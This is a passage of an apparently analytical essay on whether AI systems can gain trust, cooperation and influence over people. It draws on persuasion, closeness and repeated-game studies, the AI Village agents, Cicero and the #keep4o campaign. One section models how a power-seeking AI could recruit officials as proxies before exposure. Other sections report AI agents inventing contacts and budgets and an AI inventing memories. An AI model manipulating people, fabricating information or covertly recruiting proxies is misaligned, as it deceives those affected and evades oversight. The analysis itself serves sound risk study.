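Effects can't add up fully when conversations are frequent. If people lose 60% of an effect over a month at a steady rate, they keep about 97% of it from one day to the next. The formula then gives a limit of about 430 points for daily conversations, on a scale that stops at 100. Later conversations must eventually have smaller effects, because the listener has less room to move or the persuader has fewer new things to say.

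The evidence on claim density suggests that persuasion levels off early. In the contest between humans and AI, doubling the number of claims added only about 1.4 to 2.6 points. A second conversation held straight after the first, with just as many new claims, might therefore add about 2 points rather than another 12.9. That makes repetition a poor way to build influence on a single issue, and the true limit for monthly conversations is probably closer to 12.9 than to 21.5. Growing trust could make later conversations more effective, but in the trivia quiz experiment, the AI's lead over human persuaders shrank as the questions went on.

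No study has yet settled whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The closest attempt may be *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which 770 Italian adults talked to an AI once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model and topic, such as climate change, and reported after every session how far the conversation had changed their opinion. But the researchers describe no comparison group that went without these conversations, and they told the models to point out fallacies, not to argue for a fixed position. They have published the data but have not answered whether the effects add up. They also measured people's trust in language models before every session, so someone could use the data to check whether that trust grew.

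### From opinions to relationships

For *How Many Hours Does It Take to Make a Friend?* (2018), the communication scholar Jeffrey Hall asked adults who had recently moved and first-year university students how much time they had spent with new acquaintances. It took roughly 50 hours together to become casual friends, 90 to become friends and more than 200 to become close friends. These figures are tendencies, not requirements. People also choose to spend more time with those they already like, so the hours may be partly a result of the friendship.

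A feeling of closeness can begin much sooner. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used an exercise that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Two people take turns answering the same questions for about 15 minutes. In the "deep talk" version, the questions cover subjects such as their most treasured memory. The 492 student participants read answers from a partner who was either a real student or a fictional one created by Google's PaLM 2 model. They then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant more closeness.

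When everyone believed that their partner was human, the AI scored 4.48 after deep talk and the humans 3.85. After small talk the humans scored higher, 4.33 against 3.82, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's answers were about as long as the humans', so its advantage in deep talk did not come from saying more, though it seems to in political persuasion. The AI revealed more about itself, as measured by its use of words about feelings, relationships and the self, and people felt closer to partners who did so.

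Labelling the partner as an AI lowered closeness after deep talk from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged across actual AI and human partners. People also wrote shorter answers when they thought they were talking to a machine, but they still felt closer by the end, by about one picture on the picture scale used to rate closeness.

This was a limited contest. The partners had written all their answers beforehand and couldn't respond to anything the participant said. Each kind of talk had only six human and six AI partners, and the human partners weren't trying to make friends. The AI also invented its treasured memories, so its success counts as manipulation under the definition used here, and the closeness might not survive if participants found out.

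Closeness is also different from trust. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could transfer money to their partner, but 47.4% transferred the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse. Many people seem willing to trust a stranger with a few euros after 15 minutes, whoever the stranger is.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, came closer to measuring trust that someone could exploit. They simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam but kept every conversation platonic. For seven days, 22 volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

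The volunteers reported more trust in the AI overall. The difference was clearest for emotional trust, but the difference in how reliable they found their partners could be due to chance. They complied with the AI's request 46% of the time and with the human's 18% of the time.

With 22 volunteers, those percentages amount to about ten people against four. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have wanted one more than the other. Some might also have installed a harmless app for a polite stranger. No partner made the request on the first day, so the experiment can't show how much of the compliance came from a week of contact.

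The human partners had six hours of training and took part as an ordinary part of their jobs. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have more experience and stronger motives. The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and some described it as attentive and a good listener. If attention explains the result, much of the AI's advantage was its time and patience, which a busy human could match for one person but could not extend to a hundred people.

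### A month, and longer

If trust in an AI grew the way friendship does, people should feel better understood as the weeks pass. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship.

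At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, rose by 1.9 points a week, mainly because of the final week, when people were about to lose access.

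Warmth shifted people's view of the AI by about 14 points from tool towards friend, though on average they still saw it as more of a tool. Their view changed little after the first week. Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, even though people clearly noticed it, which is surprising if shared history builds relationships.

The effects of repeated contact showed more sign of building up when people discussed personal subjects. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. People assigned to emotional and personal conversations scored 7.2 points higher than those assigned to politics after one week, and 10.1 points higher after four. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information more than doubled. People may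 therefore come to rely on and confide in an AI they consult about their marriage more than one that argues with them about housing policy.

But the whole month included only two or three hours of conversation. By Hall's estimates, two people who had spent that long together would still be acquaintances, so the trial can't rule out deeper trust later. The trial also used a much weaker model than the best current ones.

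Reliance on AI may also grow because people get out of practice at judging things themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average, but by week four their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small, and each unaided test used only a few items. If the result holds up, people could find it harder to do without an AI even if they never came to feel closer to it.

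Long-term users of companion apps report much stronger bonds than the people in these trials. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Replika users felt closer to the app than to a close friend, and only a close family member ranked higher. These users also felt about as close to colleagues as to apps and brands, so they were probably not typical. In a similar study, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships, so heavy use evidently isn't enough to make an AI a friend.

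Studies that follow users over time have mixed results on whether people grow closer to chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews several. In one, people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks, and as time went on they found it less socially attractive and told it less about themselves. In another, active users grew more attached to a companion without becoming dependent on it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites interviews in which trust and self-disclosure deepened over time, but also a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it. Some of the trust in these relationships may therefore have existed before the repeated contact began.

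People who dislike a companion also tend to leave, so surveys of its users miss them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and got replies from 439 of them about a year later. About a quarter of those (108) had stopped using chatbots altogether, and the share could be higher among those who never replied. Still, these attachments seem to last much longer than a shift of opinion on a policy, which shrinks by more than half in a month.

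Users who are attached to an AI won't necessarily do what it asks. Some users have campaigned to keep a model they were fond of, but none of these companion studies tested whether attached users would take a serious risk because the AI asked them to. The closest evidence comes from the week-long experiment, in which participants were asked to install a harmless app.

### Which delays an AI can shorten

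Much of the slowness of building relationships comes from the limited time of the person building them. Someone who can spare ten hours a week for new acquaintances has 520 hours a year, enough for two close friends at Hall's rate of 200 hours each. An AI largely avoids this limit because it can talk to millions of people at once and give each of them as many hours as they want.

The other person's hours are harder to save. At the pace of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 200 hours would take about six years, but at an hour a day they would take less than seven months. An AI makes the faster pace easier because it is available whenever the person is free. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily, for anything from minutes to hours. The closeness exercise suggests that getting to personal subjects sooner can also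 save some of the hours. But a busy official is unlikely to give a stranger an hour a day, even if the conversation is pleasant.

Some trust can form only after certain events, and more conversation doesn't make those events more likely. A buyer learns whether a supplier will honour its contracts in a shortage only when there is a shortage. If the chance of a shortage is 20% a year, the chance that the supplier has faced at least one is 20% after a year and 67% after five.

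It can also take several such tests to justify much trust. Suppose an official thinks that half of all strangers are honest, and that a dishonest one has a 50% chance of betraying her at each opportunity. After a stranger has passed up one opportunity, she should be 67% sure they are honest. This rises to 94% after four and 97% after five. If one real opportunity comes up each year, she will need five years to be more than 95% sure.

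An AI could shorten even this wait because many users can test it at once. A system with a million users might have more chances to betray someone in a day than a human adviser has in a career. Its record helps a new user only if earlier users can recognise a betrayal and tell others about it, which again requires Coleman's closure. The record must also be of the same system, and a company may replace the model behind an assistant every few months.

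Parallel testing works less well for rare events that affect everyone together, such as a war or a banking crisis, because a million users would see how the AI behaves in only one crisis. Small tests are also a poor guide to large ones if the AI can tell them apart. A dishonest system with good judgement would behave well through thousands of minor opportunities and wait for one worth taking. The official's calculation assumes that a cheat is equally tempted every time, so it overstates how much a long record of harmless favours should reassure her.

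Some evidence suggests that newcomers can catch up faster than Dierickx and Cool's argument implies. Anne Marie Knott, David Bryce and Hart Posen (2003), in *On the Strategic Accumulation of Intangible Assets*, studied pharmaceutical companies and found that entrants could match incumbents' intangible stocks fairly quickly, so the need to accumulate a stock did not by itself keep rivals out.

The model of repeated conversations shows one way this can happen. If effects add up across contacts and a share *r* of the effect survives from one contact to the next, a persuader reaches a share 1 − *r*ⁿ of its highest sustainable level after *n* contacts. If 40% survives, three contacts are enough to reach 94% of that level, so a rival with a hundred contacts is barely ahead and its longer history gives it little protection. If 95% survives, reaching 95% of that level takes 59 contacts.

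Opinions about policy seem to fade quickly, so an AI that talked to a minister last week could well have more influence on her view of a bill than a lobbyist who made his case a year ago. A reputation for keeping one's word under pressure probably lasts much longer. If the lobbyist earned such a reputation during the last crisis, the AI may not be able to match it until the next crisis.

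## Favours, authority and organised action

The lobbyist's reputation matters to the minister because she sometimes has to act before he does. She backs his amendment this month and counts on him to bring his members round next month. She has to believe what he says about the amendment and also expect him to do his part later, when it may no longer suit him. Much of the benefit of social capital is being able to count on others to return favours, keep promises and follow instructions, even when it is against their interests.

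### When a promise is worth keeping

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to cheat. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys the experiments on it. A player's possible payoffs, from largest to smallest, are *T* (the temptation) for cheating someone who cooperates, *R* if both cooperate, *P* if both cheat, and *S* for cooperating with someone who cheats. If they play only once, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up with *P* although both would prefer *R*.

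Repetition can change this, because someone who cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Let *d* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It reflects both the player's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Cooperating throughout is worth

*R* ÷ (1 − *d*),

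while cheating now is worth *T* once and *P* in every later round, or

*T* + *dP* ÷ (1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the weight has to be at least 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A perfectly patient player does better by keeping a promise if they think the chance of another round is 60%, but by breaking it if they think the chance is 40%.

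The condition shows when cooperation can last, but people don't always cooperate when it holds. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people and found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating made sense even for players quite unsure what the other would do. People also had to learn when to cooperate. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% lifts cooperation at the start of a game from 49% to 62% among beginners, and from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth game.

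People also cooperate more when they keep meeting the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. An AI that writes once to each of a thousand strangers is in the same position as the changing partners.

### What an AI can put at stake

The minister and the AI each need to think that the other would lose something by cheating. If she expects the AI to be gone by spring, she has little reason to return its favours.

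Suppose a company has a 20% chance of replacing its model in any given month. A model that deals with someone monthly can put a weight of up to 0.8 on the next round, well above 0.5, but it has only about a 7% chance of still being there in a year to return a favour. It could keep up a series of small exchanges but couldn't credibly promise a large favour in the distant future. Its successor might honour such a promise if the company wanted it to, but that would make it the company's promise rather than the model's.

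Copying can raise or lower the stakes of betrayal for a model. If people treat a thousand copies as one party, a betrayal by one harms them all, so the stakes are high. But a copy risks almost nothing if it can return under a new name, which human swindlers also do, though more slowly.

An AI also legally owns nothing, so a supplier it cheats can't recover the money by suing it, as the supplier might with a human customer. The AI can't sue either, so people who cheat it run less risk.

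Several arrangements could make up for this:

- **Payment in advance.** The other person no longer has to trust the AI. But as Bourdieu's account of gratitude implies, an AI that settles up on the spot builds up no favours.
- **Escrow.** A third party holds a deposit that the AI's side forfeits if the AI cheats. With the payoffs above, cheating once gains 2, so a deposit of 2 is enough even if the players never meet again. If the AI puts a weight of 0.25 on the next round, about 1.3 is enough.
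- **A sponsor's guarantee.** A company or person promises to make good any loss. People then need to trust only the sponsor.
- **Useful service.** The AI supplies something that makes continued cooperation more valuable to both sides. If this raises *R* from 3 to 4, the required weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

An AI can supply service by itself if it has a computer to run on, but payment, escrow and guarantees all need somebody who can hold money or sign a contract.

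People might also trust an AI that has nothing at stake if they knew that it kept its word anyway. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, most of the models cooperated more than people did, and several cooperated almost as much with changing partners as with fixed ones. Google's Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with fixed partners and 88% with changing ones, and Alibaba's Qwen always cooperated. But a stranger who receives an email can't easily tell which model wrote it or what instructions it had.

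### A short chat before the game

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested whether an AI can talk people into cooperating. The 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for real stakes, most against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and some against another person. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, which makes the required weight 0.35. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

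Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. People who chatted before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although by the last three games the difference could have been due to chance. They almost always kept promises to cooperate, but carried out threats to punish cheating only about half the time. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the human had almost always cheated first.

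This is good evidence that an AI with no history can win cooperation within minutes. But the experimenters had already provided most of what cooperation requires: payoffs that rewarded it, a known chance of meeting again and rules that nobody could break. Since cooperating was already worthwhile, the chat may mainly have helped people to settle on it. The AI was also easy to predict, since it opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten.

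Getting people to cooperate may not take much eloquence. Anwar and Georgalos cite an earlier experiment in which a machine with a stock of pre-programmed phrases roughly doubled mutual cooperation, and another in which talking increased cooperation with language models in games played only once. Some people therefore keep their word to a machine even when they have nothing to gain from it later, at least for laboratory stakes.

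### Signatures, votes and orders

A planning officer's signature on a permit makes a building legal because the council appointed the officer, and because builders, banks and courts recognise the appointment. An engineer may understand the building far better but cannot make it legal by signing the same form.

Bourdieu describes how institutions create such differences. A competitive examination draws a sharp and lasting line between the last candidate to pass and the first to fail, even if their marks are almost the same. The law then guarantees the competence of the one who passed, while a self-taught person's competence can be challenged at any time. Groups also regulate who may act as their delegate. An AI without an official position is like the self-taught person and has to prove itself again in every conversation.

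People in positions of authority also have much less persuading to do. A colonel doesn't have to convince each soldier that a bridge is worth holding, because soldiers are used to obeying orders and know the army punishes those who don't. An AI without a rank would have to persuade them one at a time. If it needed all twenty people in a group to act, and had an independent 90% chance of persuading each one, it would succeed about 12% of the time.

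Persuasion can influence an official, but it doesn't transfer the official's authority. If a planning officer signs one permit at an AI's urging, the AI still can't sign the next. A council could decide to let an AI issue permits, but the AI's authority would come from that decision and would end if the council withdrew it, however persuasive the AI was.

### From agreeing to acting

Favours and orders matter because they get people to do things, whereas most persuasion experiments measure only what people think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by a team that includes Hackenburg, measured both. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, who talked to an AI for about seven minutes. Without revealing its aim, the AI tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs.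 A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

Compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Its effects on money and effort were smaller:

- In the first experiment, people gave the organisation 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.
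- They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a dull task that raised money for it. This result depended partly on a single petition, about child poverty.
- In the second experiment, the share who directed a 25-pence donation to the organisation rose by 6.1 points.

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second, and neither differs reliably from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. Its effect on signatures was 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for asking people to plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the AI mix all the strategies.

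These experiments had few conditions, all with fairly similar effects on signing, so they could easily have missed a weak link between opinions and actions. They would probably have detected a strong one, since they found a correlation above 0.8 between how much people felt they had learned and how far their opinions moved.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but gained signatures mainly from those who already did. It seems to have prompted many supporters to do something they already approved of. That helps a campaign but is of little use with an official who disagrees.

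These findings weaken the case that the AI's measured advantage would help it get people to act. Its lead over human debaters seems to come from supplying facts quickly, and facts were the least effective way to get signatures. It could still have an advantage in prompting action for other reasons, as it did when Hackenburg and colleagues had it ask for part of a £1 bonus.

All these acts took little effort, and the participants were being paid to listen. Signing a petition takes a minute, and nobody depends on the signer afterwards. Longer exposure doesn't necessarily lead to more demanding action. In Chmel and colleagues' experiment, months of following the creators had no detectable effect on turnout, protest or other political activity.

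### AI agents try to organise people

The AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, is a rare example of AI agents trying to organise people outside a laboratory. Several models, each with its own computer and internet access, work towards a shared goal while the public watches online. They have run two fundraisers and two public events.

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first fundraiser, which ran for 30 days in 2025, and Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) compares it with the second. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* covers the first event, at which the agents hoped to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. The main account of the second event is AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), a page with an AI-written summary and a warning of possible errors.

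| Project | Result | Help from people | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser, 2025 | $1,984 for two charities | Viewers advised the agents and gave most of the money | Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot; another invented an email address |
| Story event, June 2025 | 23 people came | A volunteer host and a livestreamer | The agents found no venue and invented a budget and a mailing list |
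| Fundraiser, 2026 | $510 | Little, because the chat was closed to people | The agents promoted it mostly to other AIs |
| Showcase, June 2026 | 15 people came, after more than 70 had signed up | An event organiser rented the venue, shopped and ran the evening | One agent lost access that day; another missed its cues |

Many of the agents' failures in 2025 were due to incompetence. They sent eight emails to venues in 26 days, and spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. AI Digest eventually told them to pick a park. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and by 2026 the agents were building working websites and checking one another's plans. Yet they raised about a quarter as much money as in 2025, and fewer people came to their event.

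Tekofsky attributes the fundraisers' results mainly to people being less excited the second time. In 2025, most donors had been watching the agents and could talk to them. By 2026, the chat was closed to visitors and an AI raising money was no longer a novelty. One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), adds in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that the human administrators had restricted unsolicited outreach to people. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether better models are better fundraisers, but it does suggest that much of the money in 2025 came from an audience that AI Digest had gathered and from curiosity that didn't last.

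Larissa Schiavo, who hosted the 2025 event, explains in *PRIMARY HOPE* why she helped the agents as a stranger. She writes that she saw their appeal on Twitter the day before and offered to read their story aloud. She was curious, she was free that evening, and she thought it would be good to have a precedent of people treating an AI's harmless request in good faith. She later learned that the agents had listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE", and admits that this flattered her, though she doubts they meant to.

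The agents had therefore won several hours of a stranger's time in about a day. They tried to thank her with a pizza but couldn't order one because they had no credit card. Schiavo writes that she knew most of the people who came, including her fiancé and one of her bosses. Her acquaintances may account for more of the turnout than the agents' publicity does.

A year later, AI Digest assigned Schiavo to help with the showcase. She offered the agents a choice of two venues and signed the rental agreement for the one they chose. The agents could make the choice, but they needed a person whose signature the venue would accept. About one in five of the people who signed up came. Free events often have low attendance because signing up takes much less effort than attending.

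The showcase also shows how suddenly an AI can become unable to keep a promise. Claude Fable 5, one of the agents, had built much of what the guests were going to use. Just after midnight on the day of the event, an administrator announced that Anthropic had suspended access to the model because of a US export control directive. The other agents covered for it, but anyone relying on Fable itself to return a favour that evening would not have received it.

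### Cicero's allies

An AI had won cooperation from strangers on a larger scale in 2022, in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves simultaneously, so nothing binds them to their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered Meta's AI system Cicero in 40 online games without telling its 82 opponents it was a machine. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for the humans, and it ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game.

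Cicero predicted what the other players would do and chose moves that would suit both itself and a potential ally. A language model then wrote messages proposing those moves, and filters removed many of the messages that made no sense or contradicted the plan. This made Cicero largely honest in a game where lying is common. It modelled how its messages would affect the current turn, but not how they might affect a relationship over the whole game.

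*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later reported on 24 games in which 69 people played knowing that a bot was taking part. Cicero won 20 of them. But when it suggested a move that a human hadn't been planning, the human made that move only 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when another human suggested it. In separate games between copies of Cicero, better messages made little difference to the score. Cicero seems to have won mostly through good strategy.

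The human players also trusted Cicero less than it deserved. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of its messages and 7.1% of those from other humans, although a rough automatic measure found that Cicero broke fewer commitments than they did. They also lied to Cicero more. By their own marking, they sent it 273 lies (about 5% of their messages to it) and sent other humans 45 (about 2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. If so, they were less honest with a partner they didn't expect to punish them, as the repeated game predicts.

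Cicero's language model is tiny by current standards, and a newer system would probably negotiate better. But the game also gave Cicero an office and armies from the first move, which an AI outside the game would lack. Whoever plays Austria commands Austria's armies, so neighbours want that player on their side, and the other players have to deal with Austria whether or not they like who is playing it.

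### Earning cooperation by being useful

A defender of the view that persuasion can replace social capital might answer that an AI could help people from the first day as well as persuade them, and that they would cooperate to keep the benefits coming. An AI that fixes a small company's software every week could withdraw that help, and the company can judge the work without knowing anything about the AI's past. Cicero's allies gained territory by working with it, and the participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment earned more by cooperating.

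This reply seems right for exchanges that people can divide into small steps. If the AI and the company each do a little every week, neither risks much at once, and the next round always comes soon. An AI works quickly enough to fit many such rounds into a month, so it might establish a working relationship much sooner than a human newcomer could.

Some kinds of cooperation, such as testifying in court or resigning as a minister over a principle, can't easily be split into small steps. People who do such things for someone else usually suffer the consequences immediately, and have to trust that the other person will still be around and grateful long afterwards.

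An AI's usefulness also gives it less of a hold over people who can easily replace it. In the example with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the 1 is what a player gets after cooperation ends. If a company can get nearly the same service from a rival model, that figure might rise to 2.5. The company would then keep its side of the bargain only if it put a weight of at least 0.8 on the future, up from 0.5. A company that has built its accounts and stock control around one system would find leaving much harder. It would have good reason to stay on friendly terms, but its contract would be with the firm that runs the system.

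## Using or faking the standing of others

A firm that signs contracts for its AI system lends that system some of its own social capital, and other people could do the same. If an AI persuaded a few well-connected people in office to use their connections and positions on its behalf, it would not have to win over a whole population or spend years earning trust. If it found nobody willing, it might invent some standing, though anyone who checked could expose the invention.

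### A few well-placed people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that an AI that wanted power could work through a human proxy, helping that person take over a country. More realistically, the AI would back many proxies at once and put more effort into those who made progress. The post cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon as proof that people can rise this far, and argues that a superintelligent AI could do whatever they did.

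One objection is that political systems limited even dictators. The post replies that dictators could still order their subjects to build weapons and factories, and that Stalin got his atomic bomb. Another objection is that these men were lucky. The post answers that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could wait too. It adds that most dictators were unusually open about wanting power and pursued it hard, which suggests that trying helps. Backing many proxies would remove any remaining dependence on luck.

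The post grew out of a conversation with a friend who thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, traders who spot a bargain buy it until it stops being one. Likewise, if power were easy to gain, ambitious people would already be using the method and others would have learned to resist it. A hacker can take over a computer suddenly, but people notice strange events and push back. The post argues that this market has failed before. Revolutions are common, and some politicians have seized power in a crisis and kept it for life. AI may itself cause the next crisis, for example through mass unemployment.

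These examples show that the market for power is far from perfectly efficient. But Lenin and Hitler led parties that took years to build, and Napoleon was a general before he was a ruler. All three rose by accumulating social capital, and an AI's proxies would presumably have to do the same. The post also concedes that most people with such ambitions fail.

An AI could avoid spending time building social capital by persuading people who already hold office. The post suggests starting with the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well and to be proud of their own models. Their companies also reach hundreds of millions of users and write software that runs almost everywhere.

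Grigori Rasputin may be a better historical parallel than any dictator. He was a Siberian peasant with no office, who gained influence over the Russian government because the tsar's family believed he could help their sick son. He needed the trust of only two people, the tsar and his wife, who had all the authority he lacked. Rivals can evidently take a long time to remove someone with this kind of influence. Others at court opposed Rasputin, but he had known the family for about eleven years by the time a group of nobles murdered him in 1916.

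### Success or exposure first

The plan requires only a few unusually persuadable people, and the experiments on strangers would probably have missed them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across 49 subgroups of listeners, and no subgroup was far easier to persuade than the rest.

People who are unusually easy to persuade are unlikely to become finance minister. A minister has advisers who read proposals first, officials who notice sudden changes of mind, and rivals who would gladly expose her for taking instructions from a machine. Lobbyists also compete for her signature, so she has had plenty of practice at saying no. But she is busy and relies on summaries, and her staff may be afraid to contradict her.

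Suppose an AI approaches officials one at a time. Each approach succeeds with probability *p*, leads to exposure with probability *q*, and otherwise comes to nothing. If the AI keeps trying until it either succeeds or is exposed, success comes first with probability

*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

If each approach has a 2% chance of success and a 2% chance of exposure, the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding before it is exposed. If the chance of exposure per approach is 10% instead, the AI's overall chance of success falls to 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. Being more cautious helps only if it reduces the chance of exposure by a larger proportion than the chance of success. If caution cuts both tenfold, to 1% and 0.2%, the overall chance is still about 17%, and the AI needs ten times as many approaches on average to reach either outcome.

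The AI's chances of success get worse if it needs several proxies. If it has to recruit three before anyone exposes it, a 50% chance of recruiting each gives 12.5% overall, and a 17% chance for each gives about 0.5%. Each recruit could also confess later, or get caught.

However, an AI could approach many people at once. If it approached a hundred officials and had a 2% chance of success with each, it would have an 87% chance of recruiting at least one. If each approach also had a 10% chance of being exposed, somebody would almost certainly raise the alarm. The outcome would then depend on what the recruit could do before the warning spread. There might be enough time to leak a document or approve a payment, but probably not to take over a country.

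Nobody knows *p* or *q* for people in high office. Known cases are a poor guide, because failed attempts are more likely to become public than successful ones. Better persuasion should raise *p*, and may lower *q* if people don't report conversations they enjoyed. But the more unusual the request, the more likely an official is to mention it to someone.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people already act on an AI's behalf without anyone recruiting them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. The campaign has continued since. Most of the events below are reported in ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report.

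| Date | What users did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Protested against the removal of GPT-4o | Restored it for paying users |
| September 2025 | Petitioned against a system that switched sensitive conversations to another model | Called it a safety measure and kept it |
| January–February 2026 | Revived an old petition, which passed 20,000 signatures, and cancelled subscriptions | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February |
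| 28 February 2026 | Held a vigil of just over 30 people outside OpenAI's headquarters | Did not bring it back |
| July–October 2026 | Asked OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or at least not to delete them | Did not reply |

By October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and a separate one to release the weights had 472. The campaign has won only once, in August 2025.

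*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counted 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked around the retirement in February. The first wave seems to have been much smaller. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025, though many other users complained on Reddit. The campaign succeeded during this first wave and failed when it was most active, which suggests that the number of supporters didn't decide the outcome.

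OpenAI's own account points to its commercial interests. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users wanted more time to adapt and preferred the model's warmth. By January it had put similar features into newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement replied that this percentage was based on roughly 800 million users, most of whom had free accounts and couldn't select the model. The objection is fair, and on the movement's figure, 0.1% would still be about 800,000 people, more than a hundred times the number of accounts that posted under the hashtag.

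The campaigners also tried to use other people's standing. They appealed to American regulators and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions. Some reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026). None of this changed OpenAI's decision to retire the model. Business customers kept it in customised versions of ChatGPT for a few more weeks, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

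It is also doubtful how far these people were acting on the model's behalf, since many were defending a product they had paid for. Of the posts in Wu's sample that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with GPT-4o, but 29% mentioned users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Lai found that some users depended on the model for their work, and that anger at losing a choice helped turn private complaints into collective protest.

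There is also no evidence that GPT-4o asked the users for help. The campaign alleges that OpenAI instructed the model to describe its replacement as a good thing. If so, the users fought for the model while OpenAI controlled what it told them. Still, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional warmth can lead people to oppose its retirement. A model that did ask for help might get more of it.

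### Communities around AI personas

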